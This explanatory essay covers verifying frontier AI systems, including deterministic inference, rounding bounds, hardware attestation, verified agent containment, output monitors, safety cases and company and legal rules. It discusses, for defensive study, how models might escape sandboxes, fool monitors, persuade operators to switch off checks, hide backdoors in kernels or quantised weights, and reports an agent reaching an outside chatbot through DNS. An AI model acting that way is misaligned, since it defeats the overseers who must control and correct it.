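One copy of the trillion-weight model fills 2 terabytes and might occupy 32 GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes three common ways of dividing the work. Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different groups of GPUs. If the model has 80 layers, four groups of eight GPUs can hold 20 layers each, and each group passes its results to the next. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across the eight GPUs in its group, so each GPU holds an eighth of the group's weights, or 62.5 gigabytes. Data parallelism adds copies of the whole model that work on different requests.

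Engineers can also divide many large models by expert. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. Different GPUs hold different experts, and each token's numbers go to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts.

Suppose engineers divide the absolute-value network between two GPUs, with relu(x) on the first and relu(−x) on the second. When x is −2, the first GPU gets 0 and the second gets 2. They exchange these partial results and add them to get 2. In a large model, one output of a layer may be the sum of thousands of products. With tensor parallelism, some layers compute each sum entirely on one GPU, but in others each GPU adds up a share of the terms, and the GPUs then add their partial sums together. Splitting a sum this way often changes the result a computer gets, even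 though the exact value is the same.

### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit number on a GPU holds about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The number of GPUs can also change the computed sum. For example, the true sum of 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1 is 2, but one GPU that adds them from left to right gets 1. If two GPUs add two numbers each and then combine the results, rounding removes the 1 from each partial sum and the total is 0.

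These differences can change what a language model writes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes running the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The program always picked the highest-scoring token, so it added no deliberate randomness, but the runs still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other 8 said "New York City".

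This variation arises mainly because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. People often attribute the variation to the unpredictable order in which a GPU's many cores finish, but Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time.

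Zhang and colleagues tested 12 set-ups, varying the batch size and the number of GPUs sharing each layer. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the small model Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 different outputs per problem, so no two set-ups agreed. Changing only the number of GPUs moved its accuracy by more than 4%. A reviewer who tests a model on one set-up therefore can't assume it will give the same outputs on another.

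### The cost of repeatable results

Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of every sum. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, so that the batch size no longer affects that order. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the effect of the number of GPUs by adding numbers in a fixed tree:

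((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

One GPU can do all of these additions, two can each take half of the expression, and four can each take a pair. The additions are the same in every case, so the rounding is also the same.

A method with lower overhead keeps the ordinary kernels and fixes the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt alone, then generates all answers in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. Ordinary kernels mostly give the same result wherever a request sits in a batch, provided the batch size stays the same.

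| Method | What no longer affects the output | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch size | 42 to 55 seconds for 1,000 short answers, instead of 26 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Batch size and the number of GPUs per layer | 22% to 63% more time |
| Zhao and colleagues | The other requests in the batch | 32.6 milliseconds for one generation step, instead of 19.4 |

The three measurements come from different models and machines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In Zhao and colleagues' own comparison, kernels like those Thinking Machines Lab introduced took 88.4 milliseconds for the same step and reduced the tokens generated per second by up to 74%.

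Zhao and colleagues prove by induction that their program's outputs are repeatable. Each request's prompt is processed alone, so the request always starts from the same state. If the state before a token is the same, the scores are the same, so the program picks the same token and reaches the same next state. The proof assumes that the weights, hardware, software and division among GPUs stay the same and that the kernels behave as described. The accompanying test covered 32 prompts on each of three models but generated at most 8 tokens per prompt, whereas the answers about Feynman didn't diverge until the 103rd token.

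Operators may be reluctant to require repeatable results because doing so can slow the model down. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that with the rewritten kernels, a single request that needed a repeatable answer cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. Its alternative is to generate tokens the fast way, recheck them periodically with a fixed order of addition, and discard any that fail. A certified agent using this method would have to delay each tool call until the check had finished, because discarding the tokens afterward wouldn't reverse an action such as a payment.

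Repeatable results can still be wrong. A program that always returns 0 for the four-number sum is repeatable, but the true sum is 2. The reviewer therefore also needs to know how far the program's output can be from the certified function's output.

### How much error a certificate can absorb

Let f be the certified function and g the function that the program actually computes. Suppose that for every input in the certified range, the two differ by at most δ. If f never exceeds B, then g never exceeds B + δ. To guarantee that the program's output stays at or below a limit L, the reviewer therefore has to prove that

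f(x) ≤ L − δ for every x in the range

The absolute-value network never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. If rounding changes its output by at most 0.001, the running program never exceeds 1.001. This proves that the program stays within a limit of 1.01, but not that it stays within a limit of 1.

Finding δ is much harder for a large model. Suppose a unit adds 10,000 numbers between −1 and 1 using 32-bit arithmetic. The standard worst-case limit on the rounding error is about 6, although the actual error would usually be below 0.001 if the numbers and their rounding errors were random. Later layers can also magnify errors. Each copy of f in the earlier zigzag network doubles small differences, so an error of 1 in 10 million could grow to about 0.1 after 20 copies. Like interval bounds, a worst-case δ for a model with many layers would probably be too large to be useful.

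The reviewer could instead assume that rounding errors don't all push in the most harmful direction. This is reasonable if nobody controls the errors, but a result that relies on it is no longer a proof. The assumption is less reasonable if a dishonest developer chose the weights, or if an attacker can change the batch size by sending extra requests.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny error can make the router switch between two experts whose scores are nearly equal, such as 0.5001 and 0.5000. Their outputs may be very different, and no small δ covers that difference, so the reviewer has to prove the bound for both experts whenever the scores are that close.

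The same kind of jump can happen at every token in generated text. Suppose the program always picks the highest-scoring token and each score is wrong by at most δ. Any token within 2δ of the top score could then be picked instead, so the proof has to cover all of them. The chosen token becomes part of the next input, so the texts can differ completely from then on. If two tokens nearly tie once in every 100 tokens, a 500-token answer has 5 near-ties and 32 possible versions. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens has 1,000 near-ties and about 10³⁰¹ possible versions. Nobody could check these one at a time, so a single argument would have to cover them all.

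Zhao and colleagues' system, MarginGate, uses the same margin while the model is running. It recomputes a token with a fixed order of addition only when the gap between the scores is small enough for rounding to change which token is picked. If the system's estimate of the possible error is right, this settles the choice without recomputing every token.

Small errors do less damage when the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The probability of token i is

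exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores and exp(z) is e to the power z. If each score is wrong by at most δ, the top of the fraction can grow by a factor of at most exp(δ) and the bottom can shrink by the same factor. The probability of any token therefore grows by a factor of at most exp(2δ), and the probability of any text of n tokens by at most exp(2δn). The same factor applies to the total probability of all the texts that would cause a catastrophe.

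With a δ of 0.001, the risk from a 500-token answer is at most 2.7 times the certified risk. Over 100,000 tokens, the same δ allows a factor of about 10⁸⁷, which makes the certificate useless. A δ of 1 in a million reduces that factor to 1.2. Some programs also exclude tokens whose probability falls below a cut-off. An error can then raise an excluded token's probability above zero, and no finite factor can bound that increase.

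Current systems are not accurate enough for these limits to help much. Zhang and colleagues found that, with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the largest difference between set-ups in the leading tokens' probabilities averaged 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the problems. If two set-ups differ by one point on a token with a probability of about 50%, at least one of them has a score that is wrong by 0.01 or more. With a δ of 0.01, the factor for a 500-token answer is about 22,000. The errors are very unlikely to all raise the probability of a catastrophe, but a proof that uses only the limit on their size has to allow for that.

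The reviewer could avoid δ by certifying the program's rounded arithmetic directly, including the order of every addition. The program would then have to be fully repeatable, and the proof would apply to only one way of dividing the model.

### Checking the distributed program

A programming mistake, like rounding, can make a program differ from the certified function. Suppose the program for the divided absolute-value network leaves out the step that adds the two partial results and returns only the first GPU's result. It would return 0 for every negative x but the right answer for every positive x, so a test on x = 3 would not reveal the mistake.

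Mistakes like this are common in real systems. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports 79 bugs in three systems that divide training among GPUs, including missing additions and partial results sent to the wrong GPUs. Such bugs often cause no crash, and ordinary rounding differences can hide them from tests.

Lu and colleagues compare two descriptions of the computation, one written as if for a single device and one planned for many GPUs. Their software replaces the numbers with symbols and uses an automated solver to try to prove that both descriptions give the same result for every input. For the absolute-value network, the solver would have to prove that the program's output equals relu(x) + relu(−x), and the proof would fail because of the missing addition.

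To handle large models, the software divides the computation into stages and proves each one separately. It also shrinks the arrays of numbers, relying on a proof that results for the small arrays also hold for larger ones with the same structure. The software took 47 hours to verify a plan for training Llama 3, with 405 billion weights, on 8,192 GPUs. It took 31 hours to verify a plan for DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights. It also caught all 14 real bugs that Lu and colleagues reproduced, each within a minute.

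These models are not much smaller than the trillion-weight example, and nobody has proved a safety property for a network anywhere near that size. The proof is feasible because it doesn't address what the weights make the model do. It assumes that the single-device description is right and that arithmetic is exact. It doesn't cover the kernels or the software that carries messages between GPUs, which often depend on vendors' code that outsiders can't inspect. Lu and colleagues considered verifying all of this impractical. Their plans are for training, which includes the forward pass, so the method could probably be adapted to deployed models, although these normally run on different software.

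*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that run finished models. Its tool, Emerge, runs a standard version of a model and a faster one, and looks for places where the intermediate numbers match. It then tries to establish a general rule for each match, such as that two differently named operations always give the same result. Emerge found 10 of 13 known bugs and 8 new ones that developers confirmed.

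Emerge proves some of these rules with a solver, but it can only test the rules about opaque kernels on random inputs. A dishonest programmer could write a kernel that gives correct results unless one particular number appears in its input, and random tests would almost certainly never include that number. The software could therefore contain a backdoor even if the weights are clean. Until someone can verify the kernels, the reviewer has to trust the people who wrote them.

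### Identifying the weights and code

A certificate has to specify exactly which weights and code it covers. It can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. The 62.5 gigabytes on each of the 32 GPUs could have their own hash, and a final hash could cover the list of 32 hashes. At 1 gigabyte a second, hashing each GPU's share takes about a minute.

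The certificate would also need hashes of the inference code, kernels, prompts, list of tools and plan for dividing the model across GPUs. A matching hash shows that a file is the certified one, but not that the GPUs have loaded it, so an operator could show the reviewer the certified file and run a different one.

Attestation is meant to close this gap. The chip contains a secret key that its owner can't read. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. The reviewer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the hashes. The signature shows which chip produced the report, and the random number shows that the report is new.

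Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, study how countries could check each other's AI development and deployment. They say that some versions of the features needed for this are already common in AI chips, because they also improve cybersecurity. These include secure boot, which controls which software a machine starts with, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and protected from the machine's operator.

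These features still require a lot of trust. A chip's report is only as reliable as its manufacturer, and Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes checking that a finished chip matches its published design and showing which model and code a machine is running if its operator tries to disguise them. They expect determined cheats to be able to get around these methods until there is substantial progress. Support for models divided among many GPUs has also lagged. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025) that confidential computing on GPUs didn't yet support work spread over several of them, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

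A report from the GPUs also doesn't cover what happens to the model's output on other machines. The program that carries out an agent's requests may run on an ordinary server, so that server would need attestation too.

Reviewers who don't trust the chips could watch them from outside. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that record the data passing between chips, or sensors that measure the chips' power use. Reviewers could then repeat part of the work on trusted machines and compare the results. This is another reason to make the program repeatable, because otherwise reviewers have to accept small differences in the results, which might hide cheating.

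Repeating part of the work can also connect the weights to the training that produced them, which would help against some of the hidden backdoors. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional demands to replay part of the training, and tests this on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Replays alone work best against widespread cheating. Replaying 300 random steps has a 95% chance of including a tampered one if the developer tampered with 1% of the steps, but only a 0.03% chance if the developer tampered with one step in a million.

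### Hardware that refuses uncertified programs

Attestation shows the reviewer what is running, but it doesn't stop anyone from running something else. In the 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys the receiving computer's safety rules. The computer checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid, so the computer's owner doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the program.

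In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed extending this idea to advanced AI, with hardware that would run only programs that come with a valid proof. This would work for the absolute-value network, whose file would contain the four weights and the two-case proof that the output is at most 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A small checker could verify the proof immediately. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model, so such hardware could not run any of them today.

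Hardware could instead run a workload only if it has a valid licence, meaning a signed statement that someone has approved that workload. Petrie and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original paper on guaranteed safe AI, propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. It would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could check the data and instructions going in and out. It could block work that has no current licence, and stop the AI chip if the owner failed to install regular updates, for example every three months. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys.

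The device could also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices could use them. Thieves who copied the encrypted weights could not run them.

Confidential computing already provides some of the parts, but the complete device is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, although they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by governments, and everyone relying on it would have to trust the supply chain. A licence also proves only that somebody signed it, so if the reviewer approved a dangerous model by mistake, the hardware would still allow it to run.

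### Changes that void the certificate

Developers often change deployed systems, and many ordinary changes produce a system that the certificate doesn't cover. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee of repeatable outputs no longer holds if developers change the chips, kernels or number formats, or divide the model differently among the GPUs. The proof about the weights would still be valid, but the reviewer would have to check the distributed program again and find a new δ.

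Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, produces a different function. The margin argument could cover this only if the outputs barely changed, but developers usually fine-tune a model to change its outputs. Some methods leave the original weights alone and add a small file of extra weights. The hash of the original file then still matches, so the certificate has to list everything the program loads.

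Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the trillion-weight model from 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes, which fits on 7 GPUs instead of 25. But this rounds the weights themselves, much more coarsely than GPU arithmetic rounds its results. If each weight is wrong by up to 0.05, a unit that adds 10,000 inputs of size 1 is typically wrong by about 3, and by 500 in the worst case. Rounding can also strengthen an effect that was almost absent. Two units that contribute 0.26x and −0.24x add up to 0.02x, but after rounding to one decimal place they add up to 0.1x, five times as much. A dishonest developer could choose weights that look harmless until someone quantises them.

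Giving the model a new tool doesn't change its weights or their hash. Any limit on the outputs of a forward pass still holds, but the same outputs can now have different effects, so the reviewer needs a new world model.

A longer context window lets the model take inputs that the proof may not cover. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, doubling the limit from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 raises the number of possible inputs from 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Rounding errors can also build up over more text. If the agent can keep notes between tasks, it can spread a plan over many of them, and a limit on the harm from any single task does little to bound the harm from the whole plan.

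Running more copies uses up the harm budget faster. With 10,000 copies instead of 1,000, the system might complete 100 billion tasks a year, and the illustrative limit for each task would fall from 1 in 100 trillion to 1 in a quadrillion. A certificate that only just met the old limit would fail the new one, even though every copy was identical to those already approved. Attestation alone doesn't solve this, because each chip's report covers only that chip's work. Baker and colleagues therefore treat finding undeclared computing as a separate task, which includes looking for hidden data centres.

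## Deciding on a first run without a full guarantee

When a frontier model is ready for its first consequential run, the reviewer will have test results, perhaps some estimates and a few proofs about parts of the system, but no complete certificate. Filan's three verdicts were "OK", "dangerous" and "don't know". One confirmed failure can justify "dangerous", but nobody can yet justify "OK" for a frontier model. Every other frontier model gets "don't know", so in most cases the decision depends on the rule for what to do after that verdict.

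### When the verdict is "don't know"

Refusing every unknown model would stop frontier development, but a reviewer who admitted them all would block only models that had already failed. Choosing a rule means weighing the benefit lost by refusing a safe model against the harm from admitting a dangerous one.

Suppose that running a model for a year has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that kills C people, and that the model's work would save B lives. Running it saves lives on average only if

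p × C < B

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and the model's medical research would save 100,000, p has to be below 1 in 80,000 for running the model to reduce average deaths. The illustrative harm budget of 1 in 10,000 would be too high. If the catastrophe would kill one million people, the same benefit would justify a risk of almost 1 in 10. Few people would accept that, so the decision probably shouldn't rest on average deaths alone.

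The formula also leaves out the possibility of running a refused model later, when there is more evidence, though nobody can undo a catastrophe. This favours waiting, at least while better evidence is on the way. But a rival may run a similar model with fewer precautions, and then one developer's refusal prevents less harm than the formula implies. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

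The main difficulty is that a reviewer who doesn't know whether a model is safe can't reliably estimate p. Someone therefore has to decide whether the developer must show that the risk is low or the reviewer must show that it is high. When the possible harm is irreversible, the developer should have to show that the risk is low, because a developer who is wrongly refused can come back with more evidence.

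In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It used smaller training runs and evaluations to gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This is sensible if small runs reveal the problems of large ones, but a capability that first appears in the large run could cause a problem that no small run had shown.

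OpenAI also expects its teams to pause an activity during a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is a false alarm. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service, Control Room, that must give permission before a model produces output for a research task. If the service fails, models get no permission and stop.

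After someone decides to stop a task, generation can continue for up to 35 seconds. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second could produce another 1,750 tokens in that time, which is enough for several tool calls. Stopping a run when doubts arise is a good rule for harms that develop slowly, but it can't replace a judgement made before the run.

### Proving what the surrounding software will do

A reviewer who can't certify the whole system may still be able to certify part of it. The program that carries out an agent's requests is ordinary code, so people can prove things about it that they can't prove about the weights. The proof in *Containment Verification*, by Royce Moon and Lav Varshney, covers every action the model might choose, so it holds even if the model has a backdoor or a hidden aim.

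Their theorem compares a short, abstract description of the program with a detailed one. It has two conditions:

- The abstract program never breaks the safety rule, whatever sequence of actions it receives.
- The two programs start in matching states. After that, every step of the detailed program matches a step that the abstract program could take in response to the same action, and if the abstract step obeys the rule, so does the detailed one.

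If both conditions hold, the detailed program never breaks the rule either. The proof is by induction, since each matching step leads to another pair of matching states.

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The rule lets an agent read files only in a chosen folder, call only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. If the model requests a file outside the folder, the program blocks the request. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The number of weights in the model doesn't affect this time, because the proof doesn't use the weights.

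The result still depends on several things that the theorem doesn't prove:

- The safety rule expresses what people want.
- The descriptions correctly represent the program and its effects.
- Dafny's verifier and compiler work correctly.
- The code that turns the model's text into an action always produces one of the permitted kinds.
- The agent has no way to affect the outside world except through the verified program.

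The last assumption means trusting the Python runtime, the operating system, the sandbox and the hardware. Moon and Varshney cite a Linux flaw that existed for nearly a decade before anyone disclosed it. The OpenAI agent that contacted an outside chatbot in September 2026 did so through DNS, the service that looks up internet addresses. A correct proof about the agent's tool program could have ruled out that route only if the program also controlled DNS requests.

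Engineers can also verify some of the software that the model runs on. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that a US defence research programme tested formally verified components, including the small operating-system kernel seL4, against sustained attacks on real systems. The components held up, even on a manned helicopter. But the proof for seL4 assumes that the hardware works correctly.

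A proof can also succeed because the rule is trivially true. Moon and Varshney used AI models to write the formal descriptions. In one experiment, a model that could see the program's code left the field for the agent's effects blank. The rule required every recorded effect to be permitted, and an empty record always meets that requirement. Dafny accepted the proof, and the description passed all three automatic quality checks.

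Even a meaningful rule becomes weaker as the permitted actions become broader. If one approved tool can run any command, the proof rules out very little. An email tool poses a similar problem because the program can check the recipient's address but not whether the message is manipulative.

More than 20 experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among AI security priorities. That seems reasonable because the method could prevent some of the most serious failures, such as an agent copying its weights to another computer, but can't address harmful content.

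### Checking outputs with a backup controller

A list of permitted actions doesn't account for the state of the world. Opening a valve may be safe when a tank is empty and dangerous when it is full. A second kind of guarantee uses a world model to check what each proposed output would do before it takes effect. Ammann describes a design with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, in which the guarantee covers all three together.

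Suppose an AI system sets the flow of water into a 100-litre tank once a minute, up to a maximum of 10 litres a minute. The backup controller can only shut the valve, and up to 10 more litres may flow in while it closes. If the tank holds L litres and the AI proposes adding u litres over the next minute, the monitor approves only if

L + u + 10 ≤ 100

At 80 litres, the checker approves any flow up to the maximum. At 85 litres, it rejects a flow of 10, and the backup shuts the valve before the level can exceed 95. If the tank starts with 90 litres or less, it provably never overflows, whatever the AI proposes, because every approved flow leaves enough room for the valve to close.

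But the method depends on an accurate world model. If the gauge reads 5 litres too low, the monitor will approve a flow of 10 when the tank really holds 85 litres. The level can then reach 95, and may rise to 105 while the valve shuts. The method also needs a working backup, which a language agent may not have.

The two guarantees prevent different catastrophes:

| How the catastrophe happens | Does a verified software boundary prevent it? | Does output checking prevent it? |
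|---|---|---|
| An agent sends its weights to an outside computer | Yes, if the rule forbids it and there is no other way out | Yes, if the monitor can recognise the weights in outgoing data |
| Permitted commands overload a power grid | Only if the rule excludes every harmful sequence of commands | Yes, if the grid model is sound and the backup can steady the grid |
| An agent exploits an unknown flaw in the operating system | No | No, if the flaw lets it bypass the monitor |
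| Many copies each contribute a harmless-looking piece | Only if the rule covers all the copies together | Only if the monitor tracks all the copies together |
| A message persuades someone to cause the harm | No | Only with a sound model of how people react |

Persuasion is a problem even for a system that controls machinery. If the AI explains its proposals to an operator, the explanation could persuade the operator to switch off the monitor. OpenAI's main process for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, doesn't cover persuasion. When OpenAI updated the framework in 2025, it said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

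### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to develop large-scale output checking through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

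The programme changed course in November 2025. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published by ARIA, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had planned to fund a team to build specialised AI that could use the programme's tools, but now expected ordinary frontier models to soon gain many of the necessary abilities. ARIA cancelled that funding round and moved £18 million towards better tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

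ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the projects were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA says rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Open availability weakens the case for a gatekeeper, because a gatekeeper around one copy of a model can't stop someone else from running another copy without it.

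Ammann, who had taken over as director by May 2026, writes in the programme's new thesis that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become "less likely", so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. It plans to help AI agents produce software and control systems that come with proofs, starting with cybersecurity. The design with a monitor and backup controller remains a possible application. The programme will run until the end of 2027.

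ARIA changed course without having built a gatekeeper for a frontier model and seen it fail. Its decision is evidence that AI progress was too fast and agreement too slow for the original plan. It is much weaker evidence about whether a gatekeeper could work for a power grid or a supply chain. For a general-purpose model, the original technical problems remain.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer can combine several kinds of incomplete evidence to argue for a run. The developer might argue that the model rarely attempts anything dangerous, that its sandbox stops most attempts, and that monitors catch most of the rest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as a way to help decide whether to develop a system, as well as whether to deploy it.

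Suppose a model attempts something catastrophic in one task in a million, the sandbox stops 99% of attempts, and the monitor stops 99% of those that get through. If the failures are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10 billion per task. A system that does 10 billion tasks a year would then cause one catastrophe a year on average. The true rate could be higher, because a model clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be good at fooling the monitor. Several good safeguards can therefore provide convincing grounds for a limited experiment and still leave far more risk than the illustrative harm budget allows.

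IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior leaders would review each safety case under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for continuing frontier reinforcement learning runs, and any one of these leaders could veto the run. The run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

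The guidelines call for some evidence beyond tests of the model's behaviour. Developers would review the training data, secure the sandbox, monitor agents live and keep tamper-proof records of what they do. They would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this would block further progress.

In November 2026, OpenAI said that it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. It tests the sandbox by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. An escape reveals a flaw, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure, because the models may not have tried their hardest.

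A model gets more access once employees start using it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI staff can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. If training stays sealed, this internal use is probably the model's first consequential run, and a safety case for training wouldn't cover it. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI added a compulsory alignment evaluation before broader internal use of its Astra models. The evaluation has the usual weaknesses of testing.

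### Company policies and laws

OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to capability levels. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, covers external deployment but only some risks from internal use.

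Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, took effect in February 2026. Delaney and colleagues note that it includes a capability threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" and that Anthropic treats sabotage by its own models inside the company as a threat. The policy therefore covers internal use as well as release. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which can include evidence beyond test scores.

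Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic's new policy dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A safety verdict of "don't know" might therefore not stop Anthropic from going ahead with a model when competitors are close behind.

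California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must review their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and report on internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to WXXI News, has substantially the same text. Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, although developers must follow the plan they publish.

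European law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks from the models' development and use, but doesn't state explicitly whether this includes internal use. The accompanying Code of Practice is clearer, requiring companies that sign it to protect against models copying themselves out of the company's systems or sabotaging the company's work, and to describe their security measures to the European AI Office.

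| Rule | Stage it covers | Evidence beyond tests of the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines | Continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | Training data, containment, monitoring and incident records |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Deployment at "High"; development too at "Critical" | Evidence that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Internal use and release | Risk reports |
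| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Release and extensive internal use | A description of safeguards, to a standard the developer chooses |
| EU law and Code of Practice | Development and use, with internal use less clearly covered by the law | Descriptions of the model's use and security measures |

None of these rules requires a proof or a mechanistic estimate from the weights. Two California bills that had passed the legislature by September 2026 concern who checks the evidence. According to Lehane, SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors.

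In November 2026, OpenAI voluntarily signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may get access to source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training). METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train.

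Apollo's task is especially similar to the reviewer's. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Answering the first question requires evidence from the training itself.

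Access is still narrower than OpenAI first promised. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. The assessors will publish reports, but the September guidelines give the vetoes to OpenAI's own leaders.

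On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry set capability thresholds, and that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building models that cross them. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They would bear the burden of proof before the more capable model exists, which is earlier than under most current rules.

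OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone, so OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.
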